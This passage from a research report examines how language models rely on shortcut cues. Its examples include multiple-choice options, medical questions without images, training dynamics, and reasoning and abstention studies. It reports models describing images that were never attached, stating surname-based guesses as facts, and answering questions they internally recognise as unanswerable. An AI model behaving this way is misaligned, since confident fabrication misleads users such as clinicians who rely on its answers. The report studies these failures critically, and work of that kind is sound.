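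One possible explanation is that the models had memorised the tests. In 2024, the researchers checked this by showing the models each question with four copies of the correct answer, four blank options or no options, and asking for the letter of the correct answer. A model could do well only if it remembered the letter. Scores exceeded the baseline in just one case, and by very little. The models therefore probably hadn't memorised the letters, but they might still have recognised the wording of a correct answer among the other options.

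Another explanation is that the options contain artefacts, patterns from the way the test was written that give away the answer. In HellaSwag, people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that the small model Qwen3-4B reached 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, after training to pick the right answer from the options without the question.

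In a 2025 study by Balepur and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the answer options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle" without the question. It picked the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. This was correct, since the question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle as the odd one out. Being the odd one out is a spurious feature here because it has nothing to do with heat.

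The third explanation is that models work out what the question probably was. In the 2024 study, Llama 2 first wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. The researchers examined 43 ARC items where it chose the right option and had written a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of them, its question meant the same as the original. When it chose a wrong option, its question never matched the original. In the 2025 study, models sometimes guessed the question while reasoning about an ARC item. Their guess matched the original 83% of the time when they answered correctly and 9% of the time when they didn't.

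These figures don't prove that guessing the question led to the right answer. A model that has already settled on the right option will tend to write a question that fits it, and that question is more likely to resemble the original. But the models' reasoning suggests that they didn't rely only on superficial patterns. They also recalled facts and ruled out options that were false regardless of the question, for example because spiders don't eat grass. On ARC, using a superficial pattern roughly halved the odds of a correct answer, while none of the other strategies had a clear effect.

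Guessing a missing question can be useful outside a test, for example when someone sends an incomplete message, but relying on a pattern among the options helps only as long as the same people keep writing tests in the same way.

### Diagnosing without the image

Medical questions often come with a case history, which can be good evidence even without the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested models on questions from two medical journals, JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), with and without the accompanying images. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers with the image, then without it:

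| Model | JAMA | NEJM | NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87, 83 | 81, 68 | 66, 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85, 75 | 80, 65 | 67, 37 |
| o3 | 85, 83 | 81, 67 | 62, 38 |
| GPT-4o | 70, 69 | 67, 37 | 46, 3 |

GPT-5 hardly needed the images for JAMA, presumably because the case histories contained enough information. Random guessing would score 20% on the 175 selected questions, many of which only asked for the diagnosis. Without the image, GPT-5 kept 38% of its advantage over guessing.

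Much of that advantage seems to have come from the wrong options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 38% to 20%. With the image, the same change raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. If GPT-5 had simply remembered the right diagnosis, it would still have found it among the new options. It must have used the original options as a group, either by remembering the set or by working out which diagnosis the others were meant to resemble.

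*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy on six tests when the images were removed. This measure understates the importance of the images because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 70% with images and 50% by guessing without them keeps 71% of its accuracy. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it also kept 71%. If every question has five options, the model kept only 57% of its advantage over guessing.

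Some studies count a question as answerable without the image if any of several models gets it right, which has a similar problem. By this measure, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) found that 46% of questions from ten domains were answerable without the image, using five models. Asadi and colleagues used the same measure with three models to remove 77% of the MicroVQA questions. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions with the images, which is worse than guessing, so these are not a fair sample of questions that need the image.

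Asadi and colleagues got a stronger result by training a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the images removed. On new questions from the same test, it beat every multimodal model they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The model they started from came out about nine months before the test, so it probably hadn't seen the answers. The trained model must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written, and those patterns would not help with a real patient.

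Sometimes the only remaining cue is the name of the finding in the question. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma-27B-text, which receives no image, got 55.3% right and scored higher than two systems that do. It got 91.8% right on one group of questions, but every finding in that group was present, and the model answered "yes" to 93% of all questions about whether a finding was present. The average of its accuracy on present findings and its accuracy on absent findings was 49%, no better than chance. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question even though it received the X-rays.

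### Do models point out that the image is missing?

An answer based on a case history can be useful to a doctor who knows that the model hasn't seen the scan. The experiments with cards and hidden questions can't show whether models would say that evidence was missing, because the models could reply only with a letter in the first, and the prompt told them to use any strategy necessary in the second. When Balepur and colleagues added "I don't know" to the options on ARC, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy with reasoning fell only from 53% to 48%, so it still usually picked one of the other options.

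In the image experiments, models have more opportunity to say that something is missing, but many don't. Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about images they never attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image without expressing doubt over 60% of the time on average. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a missing image of a crowd. An instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate of invented images to 90–100% for most models. Models invented images less often in the companies' own chat apps, unless the message mentioned an attachment.

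*OpenMedReason* (2026) reports that replacing the image with a blank one reduced the accuracy of five models by about 25%. Scores for their written reasoning, which a judge compared with a checklist for each case, fell further, by 30–51%. The models could still recall general medical facts but had trouble connecting them to the patient. This problem is hard to spot from the answer without access to the image.

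A model can notice that an image is missing and still answer. On 35 of 60 Italian medical exam questions, a model tested in *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) pointed out that the image was blank, but it abstained on only four to six. When a user expressed doubt without giving a reason, the model changed 52% of the diagnoses it had made with a blank image and 63% of those it had made with the real one.

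GPT-4o was more cautious in the study by Gu and colleagues. It scored 3% on the questions that needed an image because it often refused to answer. Unless the answers it did give were less accurate than guessing, it declined at least five out of six of these questions. Its accuracy on JAMA fell by only one point without the images, so it seems to have declined mainly where the text wasn't enough. On a test that counts refusals as wrong answers, refusing like this would score lower than GPT-5's guessing.

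Lotfinia and colleagues asked models about findings on chest X-rays without providing the X-rays. Gemma-4-26B declined all of these questions. When they sent a photograph of a cat instead, it usually replied that it couldn't answer because there was no chest. Qwen3-VL-32B answered without an X-ray and repeated 64% of the answers it had got right when it had the X-ray.

The newest models detect a blank image much more reliably. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. When 183 medical images were replaced with plain grey ones, no model reported the finding, and all nine responded with a request for a better image. The results aren't directly comparable with those from the models that invented images when an attachment was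 missing. The instructions here listed a request for a better image as a possible reply, and a grey picture is a clearer sign of a problem than a missing attachment.

The same nine models did much worse when only the decisive part of the image was missing. Gurram and colleagues erased the lesion from 219 images and filled the gap to match the surrounding tissue. The models still reported the finding in 41–62% of them. As a control, the researchers made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact. They calculated

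evidence sensitivity gap = share denied with the lesion erased − share denied with the lesion intact

where "denied" means that the model answered "absent" or referred the case to someone else. A model that ignores the lesion scores 0, and one that relies on it perfectly scores 1. The nine models scored between 0.27 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.47 for Gemini 4 Argon, so the lesion influenced their answers but often didn't decide them.

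Some of these answers may have been right, because the editing didn't always remove every sign of disease. Two specialists who didn't know which images had been edited still saw the finding in 16 of the 36 erased images they reviewed. On the other 20, the models reported it 43% of the time. They may have relied on the surrounding tissue or a visible instrument, which can be valid clues that a doctor was examining something abnormal. The models reported 27% of the erased polyps when asked specifically about polyps and 52% when asked about any abnormality, although another abnormality may have remained in some of those images.

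## Why would training teach a model to rely on one cue?

Training adjusts a neural network until its answers match a set of examples, and one cue is often enough to match most of them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore get the right answers from either shape or position, and nothing in the pictures showed which rule the researchers wanted. It learned position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once position no longer indicated the answer.

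A well-known case in language comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can correctly judge that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge" just by noticing that the first sentence contains every word of the second. But the same rule gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

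In the models' training data, complete word overlap pointed to the right answer in 2,158 examples and to the wrong one in 261, a validity of 0.89. McCoy and colleagues wrote new sentence pairs in which overlap was misleading half the time. On the misleading pairs, the four models they tested were in most cases right less than 10% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The best of the four, Google's BERT, got none right when the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom. But BERT did well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, so it seems to have had the grammatical information and not used it here.

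The 261 exceptions did little to stop models from learning the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, and a model can handle those with another shortcut, which is to treat such a negation as a sign of contradiction. The overlap rule is then right in about 94% of the remaining cases. When the researchers added misleading pairs to the training data, the models made fewer of these mistakes.

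These models had the full text of both sentences, so this was not a single-cue fallback. But a model could learn a shortcut in training that affects its choices only when better information is missing. A formal definition helps here. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core feature and a spurious one (a feature is what this report calls a cue). During training, the spurious feature adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides:

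P(answer | core, spurious) ≠ P(answer | core)

When the model is in use, a spurious feature adds nothing to a prediction once the core feature is known. For example, suppose a job applicant's test score is the core feature and the university's name is the spurious one. The name is useless to an employer who knows the score, but if the score is missing, the name may still help predict it. A cue that is spurious when the information is complete can therefore be a reasonable substitute when some of it is missing.

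### Why the easier feature wins

A network may use an easy feature even when harder ones are more accurate. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data with two classes. A single cut-off on one feature could classify 95% of examples correctly. Each of the other features could separate the classes perfectly, but this took six cut-offs because the classes alternated in seven bands along it.

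The networks used only the easy feature and got about 95% of new cases right. Scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others made no difference. The networks could learn the harder features, because they reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed the easy one. They also got 98% to almost 100% of the training examples right, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions to the easy rule instead of learning a better one.

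Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, explain how this can happen. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in whatever direction reduces the error. With the usual error measure for classification, the strength of an example's push on the weights is proportional to

1 − p

where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. With two possible answers, learning can go like this:

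1. At first p is about 0.5 for every example, so every example pushes fairly hard on the weights of all the features that would help.
2. The weight of the easy feature grows fastest.
3. The examples that the easy feature gets right soon have a p close to 1 and almost stop pushing.
4. The harder features lose the push they needed from those examples, and their weights stay small.

How much push remains depends on how valid the easy feature is. Suppose its validity is v and the network has learned to trust it exactly that much. A share v of the examples then push with a strength of 1 − v, and the exceptions, a share 1 − v, push with a strength of v. The average push towards a second feature that is always right is

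2v(1 − v)

| Validity of the easy feature | Push left for a perfect second feature |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 |

Gradient starvation is severe only when the easy feature is nearly always right in training. In Shah and colleagues' work, where it was right 95% of the time, about a fifth of the original gradient towards the better features would remain. This suggests that starvation alone doesn't explain why their networks ignored those features. Memorising the examples that the easy feature gets wrong would remove the remaining gradient.

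Pezeshki and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, strengthening the stronger of two features reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof applies to very wide networks that behave almost linearly and separate two classes using two slightly entangled features. They also point out that this starvation of the weaker feature can be useful. If the dominant feature stays reliable after training, neglecting weaker ones protects the network from fitting chance patterns. Take-the-best can do well with few data for the same reason.

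If language models learned in this extreme way, they would rely on one cue even when they had plenty of information. Shah and colleagues' networks never used the harder features, so scrambling those features did not change their answers. GPT-4.1 Nano behaved similarly, almost always buying the first product it saw. Most of the other models in the shopping and policy experiments weighed several attributes, so a milder bias towards easy cues is a more plausible explanation for their behaviour.

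### Predictive features and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature that earlier work had often mixed together. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input.

They built data sets in which they could set the two independently. Each example had two hidden numbers, one for a core feature and one for a potential shortcut, and the sign of each number indicated one of two classes. The core feature's sign matched the correct class 90% of the time, and the shortcut's matched it at most 90% of the time. The researchers spread both numbers over a list of 100 input values and amplified the shortcut, by a factor of up to 64 in some tests. Amplification made the shortcut's signal larger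 but added no information about the class.

A network should still give an informative shortcut some weight. When the shortcut is right 85% of the time and has a correlation of 0.6 with the core feature within each class, the formula for the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the shortcut's weight. That classifier is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone and 85% for the shortcut alone.

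Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best classifier:

shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best classifier's reliance

Reliance ranges from −1, when a decision depends only on the core feature, to 1, when it depends only on the shortcut. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one example network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while purely linear ones had little.

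The theory in the same paper points in the same direction. For a simplified network with one hidden layer, the feature with the larger value of

availability × μ

has more influence, where μ grows with predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, so the weaker feature wins once its amplification is more than 1.24 times as large. A feature that is right only 60% of the time would need about five times the amplification. The derivation relies on several approximations, so these numbers are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. In a linear network the bias disappears entirely.

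Availability also mattered in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds in photographs where the background was a good but imperfect clue to the type. As the background became more predictive, the networks made many more mistakes on birds whose background suggested the wrong type, far more than the best classifier would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced these mistakes.

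Predictivity is close to cue validity, except that it describes the training data rather than the choice at hand. Availability resembles salience, with the advantage that an experimenter can set it before seeing what the network does. In the bird experiment, the researchers first inferred that the background was more available from the networks' heavy use of it. Using availability to explain that heavy use would have been circular if they had not then changed the background directly.

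Availability affects what a network learns during training, while salience can also come from the prompt, as when a seller puts a phrase in capital letters. Both may be hard to separate from predictivity in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the right answer. In a bird data set with two shortcuts, the measure also failed to identify the one that the network learned later.

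A brand name might be more available than good value because the name has nearly the same form wherever it appears, whereas judging value requires comparing several numbers across the products. This is conjecture, because Hermann and colleagues tested artificial numbers and images, not the text that language models learn from.

### Shortcuts in language models

More recent experiments show that language models also learn incidental patterns. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether models fall back on a single cue, because they asked models about people whose individual details the models had never seen.

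Researchers invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers trained small language models, with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, on descriptions of half of the people. They then trained the models to answer questions about some of those people and to reply "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people.

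The stronger the link between surnames and attributes, the less often the models abstained when asked about an unfamiliar person. Larger models did no better. With no record of the person to recall, the models apparently answered from the surname, the only cue left.

An answer based on the surname can be a reasonable guess. If the correlation ρ is 0.9, the surname gives the right value at least 90% of the time for the attributes linked to it, and the researchers drew the unfamiliar people from the same invented population. The guess would be worse in a population where surnames were less predictive. The fault is that the model presents the guess as a known fact about the person. Recall of the people in the training data also got worse as the correlation grew, which is harder to excuse because the training data included the individual facts about them.

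Wang and colleagues also looked for the pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. They couldn't control the correlations in those models' training data, so they measured how often the things named in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When they appeared together more often, the models were more confident and gave the same answer more consistently, even if it was wrong. This fits the surname experiment but is weaker evidence, since articles that mention two things together may also make a wrong answer more plausible in other ways.

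Two more papers find that models take shortcuts when processing a question. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models learned to solve arithmetic problems in steps. Certain numbers, such as 0 or 19, were directly correlated with the solution, and the models skipped the intermediate reasoning more often when a problem contained one. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on links between a question's grammatical form and its subject area. Its authors call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that those models had trained on the data containing the links. They also didn't test reasoning models.

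### Could training teach good heuristics instead?

The same kind of training can also produce one-cue rules that suit the task. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on many different choice problems. In each problem, the network repeatedly chose between two options described by several attributes, and after each choice it learned which option was better. The importance of the attributes changed from problem to problem, so the network had to learn how to estimate their weights from a few examples, which researchers call meta-learning.

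Binz and colleagues also limited the network's resources. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes the limit as the number of bits needed to represent the network, so a complicated strategy had to earn its cost through better choices. Different kinds of problem then led to different rules:

- If the attributes came in order of importance, the network used mainly the first one.
- If it knew that higher values were always better but not which attributes mattered most, it weighted them equally.
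- If it knew neither, it learned a separate weight for each attribute.

Nobody built these rules into the network. In three experiments, most human participants also used the simple rule that suited the information they had.

The problems in that study came from a formula. For *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) wanted problems closer to everyday life, so they had Claude 2, a 2023 language model, invent about 7,000 for each of the three conditions. They then trained small networks on these problems and measured how unequal the resulting weights were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the weights are equal. The coefficient was 0.34 when the attributes were in order of importance, 0.07 when only their direction was known, and 0.18 when neither their order nor their direction was known.

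Jagadish and colleagues describe the first result as one-reason decision making, but this overstates it. With four attributes, the coefficient would be 0.75 if one attribute had all the weight, and 0.34 if the weights were 52%, 24%, 14% and 10%. With those weights, the top attribute could just outweigh the other three combined if all the differences were the same size, but a large difference on a lesser attribute could still change the choice. The weights that Freedman and Toni found in Qwen3-14B's policy choices give a coefficient of 0.18.

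These experiments show that training can produce sensible heuristics in small networks, but not that it has done so in large language models. Claude 2 only wrote the problems, and when Jagadish and colleagues used language models directly to predict people's choices, the language models did worse than the small networks.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) regard matching familiar patterns as the normal way neural networks solve problems, not something they resort to when better reasoning fails. They asked 142 people and 46 language models about everyday situations. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, but both people and models often say it gets warmer, apparently relying on the stove as a cue. Studdiford and Lupyan changed the activity of individual neurons in the models and found that the resemblance to people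 came mainly from neurons sensitive to a problem's particular content rather than its abstract structure. The strongest models were less like people, though. GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time, compared with 71% for people.

### What should happen when a cue's validity changes?

If models have learned fixed shortcuts, they should keep using a cue after it stops being valid. If they have learned to adapt, they should rely on it less, but only if something in the prompt reveals the change. A test therefore has to supply that information, as these cases show:

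| Situation | Fixed shortcut | Adaptive heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| The cue loses its validity and the prompt gives no sign of it | Influence stays the same | Influence stays the same |
| The prompt gives past cases in which the cue failed | Influence hardly changes | Influence falls |
| Two cues were equally valid in training, but one was more available | The available cue has more influence | Both have the same influence if neither costs more to use |

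The second row is a better test than the last row, because both accounts can predict that a model will rely on the more available cue. A network with limited resources may sensibly prefer a cue that is easier to extract. To run the test in the second row, an employer could show a model twenty past hires whose universities had nothing to do with their performance, and then measure how much weight the model gives the university's name in a new choice.

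Existing results are mixed. Most of the investment advisers that Bakshi and colleagues tested made no allowance for unreliable risk answers, which looks like a fixed habit. So does the small models' reliance on the order of names in Lehmann and colleagues' comparisons. But the models in Chu and Hou's skincare experiment discounted a clinical trial when every rival cited one, which may be good adaptation. None of these experiments varied a cue's validity in training, so they can't show which account is right.

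### Does rewarding a definite answer encourage guessing?

After learning from text, language models go through post-training, in which they learn from examples of good answers or are rewarded for giving them. The confidence needed to justify an answer depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. If training rewards right answers and scores wrong ones no lower than "I don't know", any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

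Such a reward favours this behaviour, but it remains a conjecture that rewarding definite answers has made commercial models choose on little evidence. Wang and colleagues found that even training models to abstain works less well when a strong cue suggests an answer, but they trained on examples of "I don't know" and didn't vary a reward. GPT-5 guessed at medical images it couldn't see while GPT-4o usually refused, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute this to rewards.

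Researchers could test the conjecture by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one is penalised for wrong answers, and then giving both files with little information. If the conjecture is right, the copy trained without the penalty should choose a candidate more often. It wouldn't necessarily use a worse cue, because a reward for accuracy still favours the most valid cue left in the file. Rewards may therefore explain why a model picks a candidate when it knows only the candidates' universities, but not why it would pick the one whose name comes first.

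## Do longer reasoning, added information or permission to decline help?

Longer reasoning and extra information sometimes improve a model's choices and sometimes make them worse, and many models still answer when they are free to decline. Chain-of-thought reasoning made the Qwen3 models better at comparing rivers and mountains, but those models had usually learned the relevant numbers in training. If the decisive information is missing, reasoning can't supply it, and a model may just write a longer argument for a guess.

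### An argument for stopping early

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, argues that someone who doesn't know how reliable their evidence is should sometimes stop after a few cues, even if more cues are free. Imagine an employer who is unsure how far to trust job applications in general. Each new cue tells the employer something about the candidate. It also tells them something about applications, because references that agree with the test scores suggest that both are reliable. Bogdan counts the first as a gain and the second as a cost:

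net gain from the next cue = information about the answer − information about the reliability of the evidence

According to the theorem, the net gain becomes negative before the cues run out if the uncertainty about reliability is large enough. The best policy is then to use cues in order from most to least valid and stop at that point. In one set of simulations with 30 cues, the best stopping point fell from 30 cues to 5 as the uncertainty grew. In another set, it fell only from 29 to 22.

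Penalising an employer for learning about reliability is odd, since an employer who finds out that applications are trustworthy can make better use of them. The penalty comes from the quantity minimised in the theorem, expected free energy, which belongs to a theory of how brains perceive and act. Bogdan's version penalises any move away from initial beliefs about reliability. Bogdan acknowledges that the result would disappear if the employer simply aimed for the best average outcome.

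The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the cost of another cue never falls below some fixed amount. But by the paper's formula, the total cost eventually grows only with the logarithm of the number of cues, so going from 200 cues to 400 adds about as much cost as going from 100 to 200. The cost of each additional cue therefore shrinks towards zero, and stopping early is best only if the information each one adds about the answer shrinks faster.

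The theorem equates early stopping with take-the-best only if the weights are also noncompensatory, meaning each is larger than all the smaller ones combined. Martignon and Hoffrage had shown that with such weights, weighing every cue leads to the same choices as take-the-best, so stopping early can't change the choice.

### A test with seven models

Bogdan then tested whether reasoning makes models worse at questions with no settled answer. The models were Phi-3.5, Mistral 7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They answered 45 questions under five different instructions, five times each, which gave 7,875 responses. Fourteen questions were about arithmetic or probability. The other 31 were mostly forecasts and questions about invented things, and a model got them right only if it chose "cannot be determined":

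| Instruction | Chose "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|
| Answer at once | 77.1% |
| Reason in up to 3 steps | 66.5% |
| Reason in about 7 steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about 15 steps | 64.4% |
| Reason without a limit | 62.1% |

On average, reasoning lowered the score by 12.7 percentage points. The estimated drop was 17.3 points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5) in a statistical model that allowed for differences between questions and between language models. On the arithmetic and probability questions, the score fell by only 1.7 points. Most of the drop came with the first three steps, and going from three steps to fifteen lowered the score by only another two points, so the results mainly show the effect of reasoning at all rather than of reasoning for longer.

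The effect was clear in all three Qwen models and reached almost 40 points in the 14-billion-parameter one. It was weaker and uncertain in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Mistral 7B showed no clear effect. Bogdan reports that reasoning helped Phi-3.5, the smallest model. But that benefit is relative to the arithmetic and probability questions, where Phi-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points with reasoning, so reasoning may only have done less harm on the unsettled questions. When Bogdan allowed reasoning to affect each question differently, the probability that the overall effect was negative fell to 93.5%, just under the study's preset threshold of 95%.

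The scoring measures willingness to abstain, and a model that always abstained would have got all 31 questions right. One of Bogdan's example questions is whether physicists will confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035. A model that thinks it over and answers "no" has made a sensible forecast but would be marked wrong. A question in the pilot study defined an invented type of sequence by an inequality and asked whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on qualified. The sequence satisfies the inequality, but Bogdan treated "cannot be determined" as the better answer. The study left out 46 other questions because experts would have had to grade the answers.

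The test also assumes that a reasoning step is a cue. A cue adds information, but a step may restate a fact, combine two earlier ones or withdraw a mistake. The effect changed sign when Bogdan used the number of sentences with a reasoning step that the models actually wrote, rather than the number they were told to write. Bogdan's explanation is that models choose how much to write, and may write more when they are struggling. That is plausible, but counting paragraphs instead changed the sign back, so the number of steps seems a poor measure of the number of cues.

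A more basic problem is that the theorem is about how many cues to use before choosing, so it doesn't predict when a model will decline to choose. Take-the-best always picks an option, guessing if necessary. The test is better evidence for the simpler claim that telling some models to reason makes them less willing to leave a question open.

### More reasoning, worse cues

None of those seven models was specially trained to reason at length. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested nine models that could reason at length, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1. In one task, the models predicted the grades of 500 real students from details such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time was by far the best predictor (its correlation with grades was 0.73), and several other details were almost useless.

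With no extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions depended mainly on study time. As the researchers let it reason for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. This is nearly the opposite of falling back on a single cue, because the model started with one good cue and then added bad ones. Adding bad cues can make predictions much worse. If a model gives equal weight to study time and to a detail unrelated to either study time or grades, the correlation between its predictions and the grades falls from 0.73 to 0.73/√2 = 0.52.

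When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did clearly worse with more of it, Qwen3-32B improved, and several other models showed no clear trend. When the researchers left the amount up to the models, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini did clearly worse as their reasoning got longer.

Examples largely solved the problem. Gema and colleagues added 8 or 16 other students with their actual grades to the prompt. All the models became more accurate, and extra reasoning then made little difference to eight of the nine. Claude Opus 4 kept relying on study time however long it reasoned. It may not have learned how much weight to give each factor, though. In the reasoning the researchers read, models looked for the students most similar to the new one and based the prediction on those students' grades. This works if the examples include a similar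 student, but might not help with an unusual one.

Irrelevant information can also mislead models as they reason. In another task, a prompt mentioned an apple and an orange, included as many as five sentences of unrelated mathematics, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With five distracting sentences, DeepSeek R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest answers and 30% of its longest. R1 may have written more because it was already confused, a weakness this comparison shares with Bogdan's count of steps. When the researchers set the length, R1's accuracy did not fall in this way.

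Sometimes irrelevant information helped by hiding a misleading cue. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. In one, the model was told that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and had to say how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and started on its complicated solution. When the researchers added more distracting sentences, o3 became more accurate, apparently because the puzzle was harder to recognise.

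Relevant information should help more, but the results with information cards and with web searches for investment advice were mixed.

### Noticing what is missing

Training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 data sets, which included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Training for reasoning reduced the models' ability to abstain by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which the training had covered. Larger models were hardly any better than smaller ones. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest models do better, at least with blank medical images.

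A model that answers an impossible question may have failed to detect that it was impossible, or may have detected this and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds evidence for the second explanation. Reasoning models' internal activity showed whether a problem was solvable, but the models often didn't abstain when it wasn't. Similarly, the model that pointed out blank images in Italian medical exam questions usually still gave a diagnosis. If such a model already detects that information is missing, permission to decline may not be enough, and it may need training to act on that.

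In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (October 2026), Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested training of this kind on six small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models. For each problem, the models had to estimate the probability of an event and choose whether to act. In one problem, they had to decide whether to support a student who had failed every course so far. Unnecessary support would cost 100, and failing to prevent a dropout would cost 1,000. These costs set a threshold, as in the employer's choice between hiring and abstaining. Support is the better choice if the probability of a dropout is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%.

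In half of the problems, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "The intervention takes about 45 minutes to carry out." The model had to report which cost was missing, if any, and decide only if it had both.

When the untrained models answered directly, they identified the right condition in only 11–43% of problems. Always answering that nothing was missing would have scored 50%, so overlooking gaps can't be the only fault. The model that scored 11% must have failed to recognise at least 78% of the complete problems as complete. Prompts that asked for reasoning or gave a worked example raised the larger models' scores, to 87% at best. Unlike Bogdan's instructions, these prompts told the model to check for missing costs first.

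After training on short answers without written reasoning, five of the six models identified the right condition at least 93% of the time, and the smallest Gemma model did so 85% of the time. But the models still made the wrong decision in 12–27% of the complete problems, judged by their own stated probabilities. Training them to write out their reasoning usually made them worse at both tasks.

Yamin and colleagues got better results by dividing the work between two trained models. The first, called a gate, checked whether a cost was missing and answered briefly. If nothing was missing, it passed the problem to a second model, which was trained only on decisions with complete information and wrote out its calculation. The second model made the wrong decision in 2–18% of the problems it received. For five of the six models tested, the combined system correctly identified whether a cost was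 missing and made any required decision correctly in 88–99% of problems. For the sixth, it did about as well as the gate alone. Looking for gaps and calculating the best choice apparently interfere with each other when one model does both in a single answer.

This system may abstain too readily. It treats every missing cost as a reason not to decide, but a missing number matters only if some plausible value would change the choice. Suppose the student has an 80% chance of dropping out and the cost of unnecessary support is missing. Offering support is still the better choice unless that cost exceeds 4,000, which seems very unlikely for a 45-minute meeting. A good adviser would recommend the support and mention the assumption. The models also chose from a list of possible gaps, and the missing item was the cost of a mistake, so it is unclear whether the gate would detect that a job application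 lacks a test score.

### How to test a model by removing attributes

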